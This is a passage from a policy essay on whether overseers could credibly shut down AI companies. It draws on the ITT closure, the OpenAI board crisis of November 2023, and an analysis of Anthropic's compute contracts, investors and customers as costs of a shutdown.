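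The department did not need a judge's approval. ITT protested that the department had acted "without proving a single allegation," and no court had ruled on the department's reasons. But the warnings went back years. *The ITT Collapse* (2016), a white paper critical of the company, lists a federal raid in 2004, investigations by more than a dozen state attorneys general, and fraud charges from the securities regulator in 2015. It praises the department for not treating ITT as too big to fail but says the department should have acted sooner.

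ITT's closure immediately harmed its students and staff. Fortune's *This For-Profit College Is Shutting Its Doors* (2016) reported that more than 8,000 employees were affected. *Financial Oversight of Schools* (2017), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted more than 35,000 students at 136 campuses. Students could ask the government to cancel their federal loans, but that did not give them a degree. GAO's *College Closures* found that 43 percent of borrowers at colleges that closed from 2010 through 2020 neither finished their program nor transferred. If ITT's students did no better, about 15,000 of them neither finished nor transferred.

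Taxpayers paid much more, though mostly for what ITT had done while it was open. In August 2022 the government cancelled $3.9 billion in loans for 208,000 former students, according to the White House's *Education Department Approves $3.9 Billion Group Discharge for 208,000 Borrowers*. It did so because ITT had misled students about their job prospects and whether other colleges would accept their credits. Keeping the company open would not have saved that money and would have added new loans every year. Former students also had a $1.5 billion claim in the bankruptcy. The Project on Predatory Student Lending, which represents borrowers, says this made them the largest creditor, but they would be paid only if there was money left for unsecured claims.

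The letter of credit was supposed to cover some of these losses. But ITT shut down before the 30 days were up, so the department had security for only about $93 million. An overseer who waits until a company is in trouble before asking it to pay for its own closure may bring on the closure and never get the money.

The department's warning system was also poor. It scored colleges on their finances, much as bank regulators measure capital, but GAO found that half of the colleges that closed over six years had passed their last assessment. Corinthian, another large chain, borrowed $43 million on the last day of its financial year to raise its score, then repaid the money immediately. It closed its last campuses in 2015 with a few hours' notice.

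### Why two closed and two survived

| Organization | Who depended on it | Did a court have to agree? | Was there a milder remedy? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweet Briar | About 540 students, plus staff and alumnae | The board thought not, but a lawsuit cast doubt on this | Yes: new donations and a new board | Stayed open |
| NRA | About 5 million members | Yes | Yes: repayment and removal of executives | Stayed open |
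| Trump Foundation | Almost nobody | Yes, but the foundation consented | Perhaps, but neither side wanted to keep it open | Dissolved |
| ITT | More than 35,000 students and 8,000 employees | No | Closer supervision since 2014 had not solved the problem | Closed |

The results depended on more than the number of dependants. ITT had over 60 times as many students as Sweet Briar, yet only ITT closed. Sweet Briar's supporters had lawyers, money and almost six months between the announcement and the planned closing date. ITT's students had 12 days, and those who could get their loans cancelled had less reason to fight for the college. A court order also would not have replaced ITT's missing revenue. The NRA's members did not need to sue, because the NRA was defending itself and the judge took their interests into account.

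Credibility also depends on who has to go to court. James had to win a lawsuit before anything happened to the NRA, so every delay helped the NRA. The Department of Education could act first and leave ITT to sue, and ITT might have closed before a judge heard the case. The department's kind of power makes a threat much more credible, but it also makes a mistake much harder to correct.

A company's leaders can take these obstacles into account when they judge a threat. In the earlier example, only a chance of closure above 20 percent deterred them. If they are certain that an attorney general will sue for dissolution but think a judge will grant it one time in ten, the chance of closure is 10 percent and they take the risk. Greater resolve by the attorney general cannot change that. The lawsuit might still deter them if it threatens them personally, as James's lawsuit threatened LaPierre.

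### Are these cases too unlike a technology company?

Two nonprofits, a family charity and a chain of trade schools may seem to have little in common with a company that builds advanced software. None of them had a rival about to overtake it or a product used worldwide. Four cases are also far too few to estimate how often dissolutions succeed.

The difference in size is the weakest part of this objection. ITT took in about $850 million in 2015. And if the supporters of a college with 540 students could stop its closure, the customers, investors and staff of a large technology company should be able to resist at least as strongly. The Trump Foundation's dissolution, the only easy one, is the least informative about such a company.

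The legal standard also applies beyond charities, since New York's courts developed it in cases about businesses, including the sugar refiner and the equipment-leasing firm. A Delaware judge asked to revoke the charter of OpenAI or Anthropic would not have to follow New York's precedents, but would have the same practical reasons to try something milder first.

An AI company's case would differ from the NRA's in who gets hurt. James lost largely because the NRA's executives had harmed the NRA itself. If an AI company endangered people outside it, an attorney general could more easily show a public injury, and the 1890 wording covers conduct that "tends to produce" injury as well as injury that has already happened. But New York's test also requires an abuse of some kind. Dangerous research that broke no law and stayed within the company's charter might not count as one, however large the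 expected harm. And if the danger came from a single model, the company's lawyers would offer to withdraw that model, the kind of remedy judges prefer.

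## Whether a shutdown would stop the work: OpenAI in November 2023

Even if neither judges nor those who depend on a company stop an overseer from closing it, its work may continue elsewhere. For an AI developer, the best evidence about q, the share of harm that a closure prevents, comes from OpenAI's crisis in November 2023, when the company's largest investor spent a weekend preparing to take over its staff and research.

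Much of the detail became public through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, accused the company, Altman and Microsoft of abandoning, or helping to abandon, the nonprofit's mission. He wanted $150 billion redirected to a charitable trust and the for-profit structure unwound, according to Fortune (2026). OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that, after a three-week trial, the jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims on May 18, 2026. The court never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, but the case produced sworn testimony and private messages from the crisis. The technology news site GeekWire, which reviewed more than 200 of the documents, cautions that the exhibits were a partial record selected to support Musk's claims.

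### What the board could do on paper

From 2019 the nonprofit's directors fully controlled the subsidiary that ran the business, and Fried and Reiter find that no fiduciary duty kept them from harming its investors. Every investor received a written warning that the mission took precedence over profit and that it would be wise to view the money "in the spirit of a donation." Microsoft, which had committed up to $13 billion and held 49 percent of the subsidiary, still expected a large profit. In January 2023 its president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo projecting a return of $92 billion, according to GeekWire.

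The directors could dismiss the chief executive on their own, but they could not dissolve the business without involving investors. An internal OpenAI memo from June 2019, among the exhibits that GeekWire read, gave investors a vote on any merger or dissolution, weighted by how much each had contributed. Microsoft had contributed 85 percent, so it had an effective veto despite having no seat on the board. The directors could still have ordered everyone to stop work, which would have closed the company in practice if the staff had obeyed.

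### Five days

By the autumn of 2023, departures had left OpenAI with six directors: Altman, president Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the outsiders Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Sutskever had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year, but it was not feasible while most of the board was friendly with Altman. At the outside directors' request, he wrote a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying." He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear.

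All four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted to dismiss Altman. On the night of Thursday, November 16, they told Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, that she would be interim chief executive. Murati called Microsoft on Friday, 10 to 15 minutes before the board told Altman at noon that he was dismissed. In its public statement, the board said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board also removed Brockman as a director, and within hours he and the head of research resigned from the company.

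When the executives confronted the board, Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die," according to Fried and Reiter. Toner's remark about destruction and the mission was her reply to this argument. The accounts of the exchange concern whether letting OpenAI die could ever be right. But letting it die could serve the mission only if that prevented some harm, which depended on where everyone at the company would go next.

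Microsoft was already working on that. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, texted Altman on Saturday morning, "I have one idea." By 8:25 that evening, about 32 hours after the dismissal, Microsoft's lawyers had prepared a new subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., and were ready to register it when the state office opened on Monday.

Sutskever testified that on Saturday or Sunday he and the other directors also discussed a proposal for OpenAI to merge with Anthropic, whose leaders would take over. He did not know which side had approached the other. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were much more supportive. The talks ended quickly after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

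Negotiations over Altman's return failed on Sunday. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told employees that removing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Nadella then announced that Altman, Brockman and colleagues would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team, according to Fortune (2023).

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reported. Murati and Sutskever both signed the letter, which said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone. The investment firms Thrive Capital, Khosla Ventures and Tiger Global were also pushing for Altman's return, according to South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*, and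 some investors were exploring legal action.

The employees had money at stake as well as loyalty. Patel and Nishball (2023), in *Microsoft Swallows OpenAI's Core Team*, report that OpenAI was about to hold a share sale that valued the company at more than $80 billion. Key employees' stakes would have been worth $10 million or more each. Patel and Nishball, who analyze the chip industry, assumed that the sale would no longer happen and that Microsoft would replace the lost shares with Microsoft shares.

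On Tuesday Altman negotiated who would sit on a new board while texting Microsoft to check names. Nadella rejected two candidates, Diane Greene and Bing Gordon, and later testified that they had ties to Microsoft's competitors in AI. He also said that OpenAI could have ignored his advice. Altman proposed Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Smith thought it "too risky" to leave Altman's future to Summers, but Altman accepted the arrangement.

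OpenAI announced Altman's return that night. D'Angelo was the only old director who stayed, and Altman did not get his board seat back until the following March. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Sutskever, who had voted for the settlement to save the company, called it "a Hail Mary" in his testimony, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026).

### What Microsoft could have carried on with

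Suppose the directors had held out and OpenAI had closed. That would have prevented harm only if nobody else could quickly bring together the people, model weights, computing power and intellectual property the work needed.

Employees were the hardest part of OpenAI to replace, and Microsoft was prepared to pay for them. In a deposition quoted by GeekWire, Nadella confirmed that Microsoft put the cost of absorbing the team at roughly $25 billion, or about $32 million per employee. The money was meant to match their pay and unvested shares. The offer would have put almost the whole workforce in the position of the leaders in the earlier model who could move to a partner and had little to fear from a closure.

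It is less clear how many employees would have left. Signing the letter carried little risk once hundreds of others had signed, and the signatories were asking for Altman's return, which would also save the share sale. The directors were reportedly ready to find out whether the staff would quit. But those who did not want to work for Microsoft had other choices. Nadella told the court that he wanted to stop Altman and Brockman from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, according to Courthouse News.

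Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. Microsoft already had the weights of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and the legal right to use them, according to Patel and Nishball, who also mention the image generator DALL-E 3. Closing OpenAI would therefore not have taken GPT-4 out of use.

Microsoft also owned most of the computing power. It had built OpenAI's supercomputers and provided most of its investment in OpenAI as credit for using them. Patel and Nishball estimated that Microsoft would buy more than 400,000 AI chips in the next year. Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it had diverted machines from its own AI teams. If OpenAI had closed, Microsoft could have given those machines to the new team.

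Microsoft had a licence to use OpenAI's technology and build products from it, access to the company's know-how, and the right to place 20 of its own employees inside OpenAI, Piedmont Exedra reports. Patel and Nishball did not know whether Microsoft could also use the data and code OpenAI had used to train its models. They thought the team could resume at Microsoft almost where it had left off if so, and expected a delay of four to six months if not. A new start-up would have lost more than a year, largely because it would have struggled to get enough chips.

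The licence had another gap, which mattered more for the board's purpose. Until the 2025 restructuring, Microsoft had no rights to technology that OpenAI developed after reaching artificial general intelligence. Closing the company at that point would have left Microsoft with no legal right to the most dangerous system, but the engineers who had built it would still have known how to build it.

Nadella said on the podcast On with Kara Swisher (2023) that customers need not worry if OpenAI disappeared the next day, because "we have the people, we have the compute, we have the data." But he was trying to reassure customers at the time. In court, he said Microsoft had taken "a massive dependency on OpenAI" by outsourcing much of its core development, and The American Bazaar quotes him as saying that a mass departure of OpenAI's staff would have been bad for Microsoft. These statements are consistent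 if "the people" meant the ones he was about to hire. Without them, Microsoft could have kept selling GPT-4 but might have struggled to build its successor.

### How much harm a closure would have prevented

The estimates of delay give a rough way to think about q. Suppose the danger is that somebody will build a powerful system before anyone knows how to make it safe, and that each extra month gives researchers a 2 percent chance (a figure invented for this example) of learning how. A five-month delay would then prevent about 10 percent of the expected harm, and a year's delay about 22 percent. If closing the company costs the overseer 40, as in the earlier examples, it is worth doing only if the expected harm is above about 415 for a five-month delay, or 185 for a year's delay. So by giving one investor the weights, the machines and a broad licence, OpenAI had more than doubled the expected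 harm its board would need to see before closing the company made sense.

Rivals reduce q further. If Google or Anthropic had been three months behind OpenAI, closing OpenAI would have delayed the work by three months at most, however long Microsoft took to rebuild. q would then fall to about 6 percent, and the expected harm would have to exceed 680. Patel and Nishball assumed this kind of competition when they doubted that a start-up formed by Altman could build a next-generation model before Anthropic or Google did.

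Closing OpenAI could even have made things worse. OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission, while Nadella testified that Microsoft's responsibility was to its shareholders. If the same people had continued the same work at Microsoft, no nonprofit board would have overseen them. Microsoft might have been more careful, since it had a much larger business to lose in a scandal. But if it had been even slightly less careful, and the delay had been short, q would have been negative, and closing OpenAI would have been a bad idea however courageous the board was.

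Seen this way, merging with Anthropic was more promising than letting OpenAI collapse, because it would have put the weights and the research under leaders most directors seem to have trusted more. But Microsoft could have blocked a merger under the 2019 terms, and the employees could have left for Microsoft anyway.

### Whether the power was real

Altman said on a podcast that came up at the trial that the board had the legal ability to fire him, but "in practice it didn't quite work," which he called a governance failure, according to California Insider. Other evidence supports the view that the directors never had much power. A year before they fired him, they had learned of ChatGPT's release from screenshots on Twitter. Microsoft could veto a dissolution, and it vetted the directors' replacements. McCauley testified that there were growing doubts about whether the board meaningfully oversaw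 the business at all, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

But nobody overruled the directors. Altman acknowledged in court that the outgoing board had fired him, rehired him and appointed its successors. Investors talked about suing but had to wait for the directors to change their minds. To persuade them, Altman gave up his board seat and accepted an investigation. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) quotes Noam Brown, a researcher who signed the letter, warning that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern." This threat to make the board's power worthless would have been unnecessary if the board had had none.

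The evidence is stronger that the directors had real power and used it badly. Sutskever testified that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. Most or all of the screenshots in his memo came from Murati, and he did not check her accounts with the others involved because "it didn't occur to me." One complaint concerned the safety review of a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, and he later realized he had known about it only secondhand. The directors then gave Murati, their main source, whom they had chosen to replace Altman, less than a day to prepare. Within four days she had signed a letter demanding that they resign.

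The directors also failed to explain their decision. Nadella said he could not get clear answers about why they had acted and called the affair "amateur city." McCauley testified that the directors, meanwhile, heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup." Sutskever had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way. A board with a willing successor, a few senior allies and a public account of its reasons would surely have kept more of the employees.

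The board did have some reason for secrecy, because if Sutskever was right about Altman, consulting more people would have given Altman time to stop the vote. Better preparation also would not have changed Microsoft's licence or the value of the employees' shares. It might have made the dismissal last, but an overseer who wants to close a company does not need a good replacement for its chief executive, and needs allies mainly to keep the work from restarting elsewhere.

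A third view is that the crisis shows little about shutdown powers, because the board was trying to replace an executive and keep the company. The new directors hired the law firm WilmerHale to review Altman's dismissal, and OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the firm's findings attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. Toner's testimony is largely consistent with this. She said that no single event had caused the dismissal and described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight," Fortune reported.

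Trust and safety were hard to separate at OpenAI, though. Sutskever's memo also accused Altman of creating an environment "not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence." And directors who get most of their information from the chief executive cannot judge how dangerous the company's work is if they don't believe that information. McCauley told the court that the board had real doubts about whether it could believe Altman, at a time when the stakes for safety were about to get much higher.

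The aftermath is also hard to interpret. Fried and Reiter think the directors may have made OpenAI less safe, since Altman stayed while Sutskever, Murati and other researchers known for their concern about safety eventually left to start competing companies. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which studied how to control very powerful AI, shortly after Sutskever's departure in May 2024. But Sutskever testified that he left because he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, so the crisis may not have been the reason.

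The objection that nobody tried to close OpenAI is a good one when applied to the directors' willingness to do so. They had not concluded that the company was too dangerous to exist, so their retreat is little evidence of what they would have done if they had. The objection is much weaker against the evidence about q, because Microsoft would have had the same weights, machines and licence whatever the board's reason for closing the company, and a closure would have left all 770 employees looking for work.

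In 2023 OpenAI's employees were reacting to the unexplained dismissal of a popular leader, and most of them saw no danger in continuing their work at Microsoft. If the board had shown them convincing evidence that their next model could cause a catastrophe, some would probably have refused to rebuild it anywhere, and Microsoft might have hesitated to ask them. The directors' reasons would then have affected q itself, because engineers who believe the warning are less likely to restart the work.

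## How investors, partners and customers raise the cost of a shutdown

Microsoft's job offer to OpenAI's staff in 2023 lowered q, the share of harm that closing the company would have prevented. Outsiders can also raise c, everything the overseer loses by closing a company. They had far more at stake by late 2026 than in 2023. OpenAI's planned share sale in 2023 valued it at a little over $80 billion. Anthropic was worth $1.6 trillion at the end of its first week on the stock market, as Dina reported in *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (2026).

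An outsider's loss counts toward c only if it matters to the overseer, who may care about the people who lose money, fear their retaliation, or own the same shares.

Many outsiders can threaten only to stop cooperating. Lenders can stop lending, and employees can resign. These threats worry an overseer who wants the company to survive, but they have little force against one who means to close it, since a closure ends the loans and the jobs anyway. They therefore protect a company more from partial stops than from a full shutdown.

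### What Anthropic has promised to pay

AI developers need huge numbers of chips and rent most of them under multi-year contracts. Published totals for Anthropic's contracts range from $417 billion to about $900 billion, mainly because they count different things. Anthropic published its S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public, on October 26, 2026. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) points out that Anthropic left the totals blank in its table of commitments, so readers had to add up the contracts themselves.

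*Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reported $417 billion in future leases of computing and infrastructure. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave $567 billion as a maximum for computing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) counted at least $475 billion in cloud services, meaning the use of other companies' data centers, and up to $750 billion including chip leases. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gave roughly $800 billion for all computing commitments.

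By November 10, Anthropic had supplied the missing figures, reporting $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). About $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

The company's own total is the best one to use, but the company may not owe all of it and could end up paying more. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) breaks down a slightly earlier version of the total. About $213.8 billion of that version was for contracts that could be terminated or that depended on conditions, such as a supplier finding the money to build. It excluded another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments because those contracts had no fixed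 price.

The minimum payments are the hardest to escape. Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, or about $276 billion in all, even if it uses less computing than those amounts would buy. Zinner explains that Anthropic can end each of these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches it and doesn't fix the breach. Closing Anthropic would therefore not cancel the payments. The suppliers would become creditors, who are paid before stockholders when a company dissolves.

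Anthropic could pay a large part of those claims. It had $131 billion on hand before its stock market offering, according to Mowshowitz, and expected to keep about $117 billion of what it raised, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The total of about $248 billion, less whatever it has spent since, would cover nine-tenths of the three minimums. The suppliers could reduce their losses by renting the machines to somebody else, but stockholders might well get nothing.

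### Finance that has to keep coming

A company that always needs more money is vulnerable to any hint that it might close. Even a partial stop can be dangerous, because investors may fear that a full shutdown will follow. Some of Anthropic's agreements also make funding conditional. Google has promised up to $10 billion more but can defer some of it if Anthropic misses revenue targets. Amazon has promised up to $15 billion in $5 billion installments, each tied to a milestone in computing capacity. An overseer who held back a major product for six months could cause Anthropic to miss a revenue target, and any deferred financing would add to the cost of the delay.

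Anthropic also depends on growth. Kahn quotes its warning to investors that "we must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments. In the third quarter of 2026 it took in $17.0 billion but made an operating loss of $567 million, largely because it had rented $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) describes growing "fear and exasperation" among lenders to the industry.

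But Anthropic could hold out for a long time without them. Even with no revenue, its $248 billion would cover three and a half years of commitments at the coming year's rate, though only a little over half of what falls due by the end of 2030. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in December 2025 that the company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile, so that it can still pay its bills if demand disappoints. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson, 2026) uses Anthropic as a case study to argue that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in computing.

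So Anthropic's overseers could probably order a pause of several months without bankrupting the company. But the cash reserve also weakens Schelling's tactic of creating a small risk of ruin. The tactic works partly by frightening lenders, who can do less harm to a company with this much cash.

### Suppliers who would fail in turn

Google, Amazon and Microsoft could survive the loss of Anthropic's business. But smaller suppliers often borrow to buy chips, and a long contract with an AI developer helps persuade lenders they will be repaid. Suppose a supplier borrows $20 billion for a data center, owes its lenders $4 billion a year and expects $5 billion a year from Anthropic. If Anthropic closes and new tenants pay only $3 billion a year, the supplier cannot pay its lenders in full, and the losses spread to people who had no dealings with Anthropic.

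*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes a new warning from Anthropic that some of its suppliers need outside financing and may deliver late, or not at all, if they can't get it. Some larger suppliers are also financially exposed to Anthropic. SpaceX, which rents computing to AI companies through its SpaceXAI business, earned about $5.0 billion, or 34.5 percent of its revenue, in the third quarter from a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

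According to *Who Pays for the AI Buildout?* (Zinner, 2026), OpenAI's supplier Oracle borrowed $46 billion in the year to May 2026, while its operations produced $32 billion in cash. It had $638 billion in signed contracts still to deliver, and much of the recent increase came from large AI contracts.

How much a closure would hurt these firms depends on who else wants their machines. A supplier might find a new tenant quickly if other developers were still short of computing power, but it might find none if the closure had made investors doubt the whole industry.

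The damage would also depend on the date of the shutdown. Patience, an industry analyst, noted on the day Anthropic's shares began trading that the company could already terminate a $34.9 billion contract with Lambda, a supplier that had missed a lease deadline. A contract with Nscale worth up to $44.6 billion depended on financing that nobody had found. If a supplier has not yet borrowed to build a data center, losing the contract for it can't leave the supplier bankrupt from that debt. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic expects to pay nearly all of the conditional $213.8 billion after September 2027. Closing Anthropic in late 2026 would therefore strand far fewer borrowers than closing it in 2028. This is the earlier problem of acting too early or too late, with c rising as the data centers are built.

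The cost of a shutdown rises more slowly when contracts are easy to end. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI up to $120.5 billion, but from early 2027 either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anyone who lends against that income should already have allowed for losing it within months.

### Partners who own shares

Many of the companies that supply Anthropic also own part of it. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold $26.0 billion of shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, NVIDIA and TSMC Partners, all of which make chips or memory or rent out computing power (Anthropic, 2026). Amazon did not buy any of these shares but already had the largest stake of any supplier. Zinner puts Amazon's holding at 14.6 percent and Google's at 13.4 percent, so each was worth more than $200 billion at the end of the first week of trading.

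Amazon, Google and Microsoft all invest in Anthropic, rent it computing, sell its Claude models to their own customers and offer competing models, as Rijo (2026) shows in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. A partner with so many roles could make trouble for an overseer by delaying new capacity, refusing further financing or enforcing its contracts strictly.

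Anthropic's partners nevertheless have less leverage than Microsoft had over OpenAI in 2023. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic partners mainly hold Class N shares, which carry no vote except where the law requires one. Claude also runs on several kinds of chip from competing suppliers, so no single partner could take over the staff and the machines in a weekend. Patience adds that the big cloud companies together still have considerable influence over Anthropic's costs. Zinner cautions that contractual rights are not evidence that any supplier has used them to apply pressure.

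The partners' losses from a closure would also be smaller than their stakes suggest. Google would lose its shares and its best customer for chips, but its Gemini models would gain some of Claude's users. That gives Google less reason to resist, though it lowers q if Gemini poses the same dangers.

OpenAI has not sold shares to the public, so it has published no comparable list of contracts. In November 2025 Altman put its computing commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The month before, OpenAI and Microsoft had announced terms under which Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI Group and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft also gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing, which made it easier for OpenAI to use other suppliers.

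Those terms also extended Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models until 2032, including models built after OpenAI reaches artificial general intelligence, which the 2023 licence did not cover. The licence would reduce Microsoft's loss if OpenAI closed, so Microsoft might fight a closure less hard.

### Employees, leaders and endowments

AI companies pay many of their staff partly in shares. A note in the Harvard Law Review calls such people "superstakeholders." They own part of the company the overseer would shut down, and it can hardly run without them.

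Employees of a listed company can sell their shares a little at a time once the rules allow it, whereas OpenAI's staff in 2023 were waiting for one large share sale. Those who have already sold have less reason to fight a shutdown. If an overseer announced a closure, the shares that people still held would lose most of their value within minutes.

Valuable shares also raise L, the amount that the company's leaders lose in a closure, which helps the overseer. In the earlier example, leaders who stood to gain 10 and lose 50 would comply only if they thought the chance of closure was above 20 percent. Suppose the company grows until they stand to gain 20 from a forbidden risk and lose 200 in a closure. They will now comply if they think the chance is above 10 percent. So although growth makes the threat harder to believe, a smaller perceived chance of closure is enough to make the leaders comply.

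The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct problem, because its endowment is mostly stock in the company it oversees. The foundation received about 26 percent of OpenAI Group in the 2025 restructuring. OpenAI's latest private valuation target was $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At that price, a 26 percent stake would be worth $325 billion, and closing the company would destroy nearly all of that value.

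This can matter even if the directors aren't greedy. In the earlier example, a mission-minded overseer expected a loss of 15 from closing the company and closed it to prevent a harm of 30. If the same overseer also expects to do 20 worth of good by giving the endowment away, the loss from closing rises to 35, and the overseer keeps the company open.

An endowment should not stop the Foundation from acting against a large enough danger. Suppose a catastrophe would do $100 trillion of damage, somewhat less than a year of the world's economic output, and closing OpenAI would prevent a tenth of it. If the Foundation counts a dollar of lost endowment the same as a dollar of damage, closing is worth the loss of its $325 billion endowment once the chance of catastrophe passes 3.25 percent. If it also counts the other owners' shares, the total loss is $1.25 trillion and the chance has to pass 12.5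 percent. Most people would want a dangerous company stopped at a much lower chance than that, but the Foundation would have a respectable argument for waiting.

Anthropic's trust does not face this conflict, because its special shares have no economic value and Anthropic describes its trustees as "financially disinterested." If the trustees had the votes, they could close the company without making themselves or the trust poorer.

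### Customers

Businesses provided about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 and mostly paid for what they used. Kahn reports that many of them can cut back or leave with little or no notice. These terms are awkward for Anthropic, which has to pay for its computing either way, but they suggest that many customers could switch to another company's model if they had to.

If Anthropic closed, its customers might have trouble finding capacity elsewhere. A November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience cites, asked companies whether usage limits had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days. Among those using Claude, 62 percent said yes, compared with 37 percent for ChatGPT and 32 percent for Gemini. Customers already cope with frequent interruptions, but a shutdown would send them all at once to rivals that are also short of capacity. The computers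 Anthropic had rented would eventually become available, so the shortage would probably be worst in the first few weeks.

Anthropic is also trying to keep customers longer by offering discounts to those who sign multi-year contracts they can't cancel. By June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion in signed business still to deliver, which is less than one quarter's revenue. If that backlog grows, an overseer will have to consider more customers who have built their operations around Claude and have a legal right to keep using it.

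Customers have little direct influence over a trust, but they have more over an elected attorney general, because employers whose software had stopped working would complain to the voters who elect that official. When the customers include government agencies, the officials who could order a closure also depend on the product.

### Are AI companies too big to fail?

In August 2026 Jeff Schmid, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, asked whether the AI sector was becoming too big to fail, a term first used for banks. Stanciuc reported in *Fed official is asking whether AI is becoming ‘too big to fail’* (2026) that Schmid thought the scale of investment deserved scrutiny for its effect on the whole economy. The Kansas City Fed's *Beyond Valuations* argues that the financial risks go beyond overpriced shares and may include long-term changes to the economy's structure.

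In Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026), Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh projects that spending on data centers, power and chips will total $10.3 trillion from 2025 to 2032. That averages 3.63 percent of American output a year, a larger share than the railroad, highway or telecommunications booms took. Much of the money is borrowed. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman Warns Disappointing AI Returns Could Trigger Equity Correction* (2026) puts AI-linked borrowing at more than $800 billion for 2026. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, warned in November that disappointing returns from AI could set off a large fall in share prices.

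Another Federal Reserve official, Governor Michael Barr, said that AI companies had over $3 trillion in obligations that do not appear on their balance sheets, according to EconoTimes' *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion* (2026). He added that complex financing could make it hard for investors to tell who would bear the losses. That uncertainty could protect an AI company, as similar uncertainty seems to have protected HSBC.

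One company is still a small part of the total. Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate it would spend about $40 billion a year, around 3 percent of the average annual spending in the Brookings projection. If it keeps to its contracts, its payments up to 2030 will average over $100 billion a year, or about 8 percent of that average.

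The economy could absorb the loss of that spending more easily than a general panic. Whether investors panicked might depend on why the overseer acted. If the overseer closed Anthropic over misconduct specific to the company, investors could move their money to its rivals. But if it acted because the technology itself had become too dangerous, investors would expect other developers to close next. The wider economic cost would then be highest in the kind of case people want a shutdown power for.

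Some American critics want the government to rule out rescues in advance. Schiff (2026), a Democratic senator from California, wrote that Congress must make clear that "no AI company is too big to fail" and that taxpayers will not fund a bailout. *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Sherer's report for the Open Markets Institute, urges policymakers to prepare now to resist demands for one. If lenders and suppliers believed a promise of no bailouts, lenders would be more careful and fewer suppliers would borrow heavily in reliance on one customer. But the promise has the same weakness that Kydland and Prescott found in a promise never to build levees. A later Congress would have good reasons to break it if several large lenders were about to fail.

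A ban on bailouts could also make a deliberate shutdown less likely. Schiff and Sherer write about companies that run out of money, whereas an overseer might have to close one with $248 billion. The company's suppliers and their lenders would suffer in either case. Officials who knew they couldn't protect those lenders would be more reluctant to order the closure. The government could in principle protect an AI company's suppliers, as it protected Silicon Valley Bank's depositors, but this would encourage suppliers to depend even more on one customer.

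### Which costs bind the overseer

| Source of the cost | Who loses first | How it reaches the overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Finance that must be renewed | The company | Makes partial stops riskier, with little force against a full shutdown |
| Long computing contracts | Suppliers and their lenders | Through lawsuits and concern for the wider economy |
| Partners' shares | Amazon, Google, Microsoft and others | Through pressure on the company |
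| Employees' shares | Employees | Through threats to resign or to continue the work elsewhere |
| The overseer's endowment | The overseer | Directly |
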